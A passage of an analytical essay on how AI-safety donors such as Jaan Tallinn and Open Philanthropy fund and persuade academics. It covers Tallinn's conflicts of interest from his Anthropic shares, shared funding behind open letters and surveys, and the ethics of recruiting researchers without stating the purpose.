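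The philosopher William MacAskill replied publicly. He is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that many of the field's donors support. He said it pained him that people had discouraged publication. He offered to fund or otherwise encourage detailed criticism of the movement's ideas, and promised to consider suggestions by the end of January.

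That generous answer suggests that not every funder wanted critics to keep quiet. But it came after Cremer and Kemp had faced the consequences of their criticism, and a donor who pays for criticism still chooses the critics. Cremer wanted larger changes, including breaking up the big funders, making their decisions transparent and protecting whistle-blowers. Long grants might also help, because a scientist on a ten-year grant, like the one Cambridge's AI centre received, can disagree with the donor in the second year with less fear of losing funding.

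### Tallinn's shares in AI companies

Tallinn has also invested in companies that build the technology he warns about. He was an early backer of the London company DeepMind and sat on its board. According to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, his stake reached 1 per cent, and Google bought the company in 2014 for $650 million. He therefore had a financial interest in AI while helping to start CSER. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic and invested again the next year, paying about $60 million in total.

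He explained his reasoning in 2023 in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, saying he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". If a company will raise a certain sum anyway, an investor who worries about safety can replace one who doesn't without giving the company more to spend. Ámbito reports that he asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capital funds first, so that his money would replace someone else's. He has also told an Estonian newspaper, quoted in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, that he invests in AI companies so that he can be there and talk to people. ERR News' *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal profile, adds that he believes he can use the returns to support safety nonprofits.

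Asking for rival offers was a sensible precaution, but Tallinn led the round, and that may still have reassured investors who would otherwise have hesitated. His reputation may also have helped convince safety-minded engineers that Anthropic was a good place to work. One critic suggested to him that venture capitalists were already interested enough for the company to have raised a few hundred million dollars without him. If so, his money did little to speed up AI, but the investment was worthwhile only if he had more influence than the investor he replaced. He took no board seat, though he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

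Tallinn has made some of the criticisms himself. He told Semafor it was great to have a safety-focused company, but "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the race. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn said "Plan A failed" of his strategy as a whole, though he still thought Anthropic was the most careful of the laboratories.

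Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made Tallinn's financial interest in the company very large. His exact holding is not public, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. CzechCrunch reports a Forbes estimate of 1.15 per cent. At the offer price of $83 a share, that stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid for it. The shares opened at $111.50, which made the stake worth about $21 billion, but fell below $83 within a week. On the Forbes estimate, each $1 rise in the share price adds nearly $190 million to the value of his stake. Ámbito puts his total giving to AI safety, biosecurity and research on existential risk at a little over $140 million.

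He can't sell his shares yet, because early shareholders have to wait up to a year. Once he can, both this objection and the first will grow stronger. If he gave away 1 per cent of a $15.6 billion stake each year, or about $156 million, many more academics might come to depend on him.

Critics can also say that Tallinn's warnings are good for business. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, the BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, while others regard stark predictions as product hype. Both suspicions are reasonable about an AI company, but they fit Tallinn less well, since he held his beliefs before he made either investment and his proposal would probably cost him a great deal of money. He told the BBC in December 2026 that he expected "extinction in the next few years"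 unless people kept AI under control. He wanted the training of new models to stop, though people could keep using the current ones. That might preserve Anthropic's lead, but investors who paid for growth would hardly welcome it.

Tallinn also praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Infobae's *Un inversor de Anthropic advirtió que la IA puede llevar a la* (2026) dates the government's action to June, when Anthropic suspended access to two models because of a national security order, which officials lifted on 1 July. Few investors applaud a government for taking their company's product off the market, so Tallinn very probably means what he says. He could still be wrong, and his shares could affect his judgement in ways he wouldn't notice, for example about which laboratory is the most careful.

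Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, dealt with the conflict differently. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, which will have more to give away if the shares rise. The transfer removes the suspicion of greed but not the influence that comes with the money. A much simpler step for a persuader is to mention the shares before making the argument.

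### Shared donors behind letters and surveys

The Logic, a Canadian business publication, argued in 2023 that the open letters on AI were part of a coordinated and well-funded campaign. In its investigation, Brownell found that Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the two best-known letters of that year, as well as Russell's centre at Berkeley. Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of Open Philanthropy's funds. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was put off the Singularity Institute in 2011 by the institute's lack of expert endorsements.

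Brena, the retired researcher who signed the first letter but not the second, had not known that the two organisations shared a donor. He thought tracing the funding was a good idea. Sutton called the letters "a concerted effort" to change which opinions people regard as acceptable.

Aguirre replied that the Future of Life Institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. Bengio said he belonged to neither organisation and was not an effective altruist. L'Allié, who had received grants of $87,000 and $17,000 from a fund linked to the movement, agreed that it was "entirely valid" to question people's motives, but said he had mostly met "well-meaning nerds".

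Brownell's evidence shows that the organisers had a common donor and worked together. People who share a goal usually work together, and coordinated petitions by climate campaigners are no reason to doubt climate science. The shared funding matters more when someone presents the letters as separate judgements, because endorsements that come through one network count for less than the same number of independent ones. The funding doesn't explain why Hinton or Bengio signed, because neither needed the money.

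Funding is a harder problem for surveys, which are meant to find out what scientists think independently of any campaign. AI Impacts, which ran Katja Grace's survey of 2,778 researchers, has received some of its money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the questions as well as the funding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was one of roughly 20,000 people the group invited, but he declined after reading the questions. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which he said not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

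Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She responded to the suggestion of bias by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought.

Her first answer is good, but it doesn't address Dietterich's refusal. If sceptics dislike the questions and decline more often, the results will overstate how worried researchers are. About 14 per cent of those invited took part, and half of those who did put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent or more. If everyone who didn't take part would have given a lower figure, the true share of those invited who hold that view would be only about 7 per cent. It is surely higher, but nobody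 can tell from the survey alone by how much. The problem would be the same with any donor. Grace's group could reduce it by letting a sceptic such as Dietterich help write the next set of questions.

### When the listener doesn't know the purpose

Tallinn hoped that CSER's work on more familiar dangers would act as "gateway drugs" and lead people to AI. Gates invited researchers to a paid study of their views on AI without mentioning AI safety. Both practices rely to some extent on people not knowing the persuader's full purpose. One way to judge them is to ask whether those people would object if they learned it.

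Rees would have had nothing to object to, because Tallinn had told Price openly what he was trying to do. The case is less certain for a young biologist who joined CSER to study pandemics. On hearing about the gateway drugs, the biologist might be annoyed or amused, but would have no real grievance as long as the job was genuine and they could study pandemics for as long as they liked. It is fairly harmless to hope that they will change their mind, but they would have a real grievance if their contract depended on eventually moving to AI and nobody had told them.

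The researchers Gates interviewed had agreed to talk about the future of AI, and the interviews covered that subject. Gates also had a legitimate reason to leave safety out of the invitation, because mentioning it could have biased the sample. Some participants might still have minded learning that the interviewer also cared whether they were persuaded, but telling them briefly at the end of the call would have dealt with this. Someone who only wants to recruit people has no sample to bias and should state that aim at the start, as Arkose did.

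The test is weak because the persuader answers on the listener's behalf and has an interest in a favourable answer. It is better to tell people afterwards how the persuader tried to convince them and see how they react. Those who were not persuaded are the most informative, because people who have come to agree rarely mind how it happened. By this standard, Tallinn did rather well at Jesus College, where he was tactless but nobody at the table could have felt misled.

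### Whether eminent scientists are the right people to ask

Yudkowsky, whose essays had first persuaded Tallinn, doubted that funders could get great alignment work by paying acclaimed geniuses from other fields $5 million each. He made the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Such people probably don't know where the real difficulties are, he wrote, and can't tell good work from bad. Funders can't either unless he stands over them and evaluates everything, which he did not have the stamina to do. He conceded that very talented people were more likely to succeed than a random stranger, particularly if they were in their twenties, were truly interested and had done the reading. He was somewhat more hopeful about offering large rewards to anyone who produced good work.

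Yudkowsky is probably right about the funders. Tallinn can look for a flaw in an argument, but judging a research programme takes years of experience in the subject. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study how language models work, wryly explained why academics were taking up research into what happens inside neural networks, a fashionable branch of AI safety: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A professor can easily rename a project to suit a donor, and the donor may never notice that the work is the same. But Yudkowsky's alternative also needs a judge, and if he is the only person qualified, nobody else can find his mistakes.

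His argument also applies mainly to paying outsiders for research. Russell and Bengio already worked on AI, and they started their own research programmes after becoming convinced. Eminent scientists can also help by supervising students, even if they solve nothing themselves. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Saphra says academia is "not hurting for students" who want to work on safety. The shortage of supervisors is presumably greater, and an established professor can supervise students for decades.

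The field also needs people who will point out its mistakes. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes safety researchers who live, work and socialise together in a few places, and often publish on their own forums. Academics who study language complain that newcomers from this community ignore the established conferences and rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers has compared work on AI scheming to the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted a result read too much into what they saw.

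In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". His complaint about speed is fair, but outsiders are the most likely to notice errors that insiders no longer see.

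A clumsy approach could make academics outside the field less willing to help. Saphra compared academics' old wariness of the field to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Brook suspected that Arkose's potential funders had worried about putting academics off. There is little evidence of how often this happens. Bengio came round despite his disputes with Krueger, and Sutton seems to have objected to the arguments rather than to anyone's manners. An advocate worried about doing harm could ask a professor to look for mistakes in a particular safety paper, since the criticism would be useful to the field even if the professor thought the paper was terrible.
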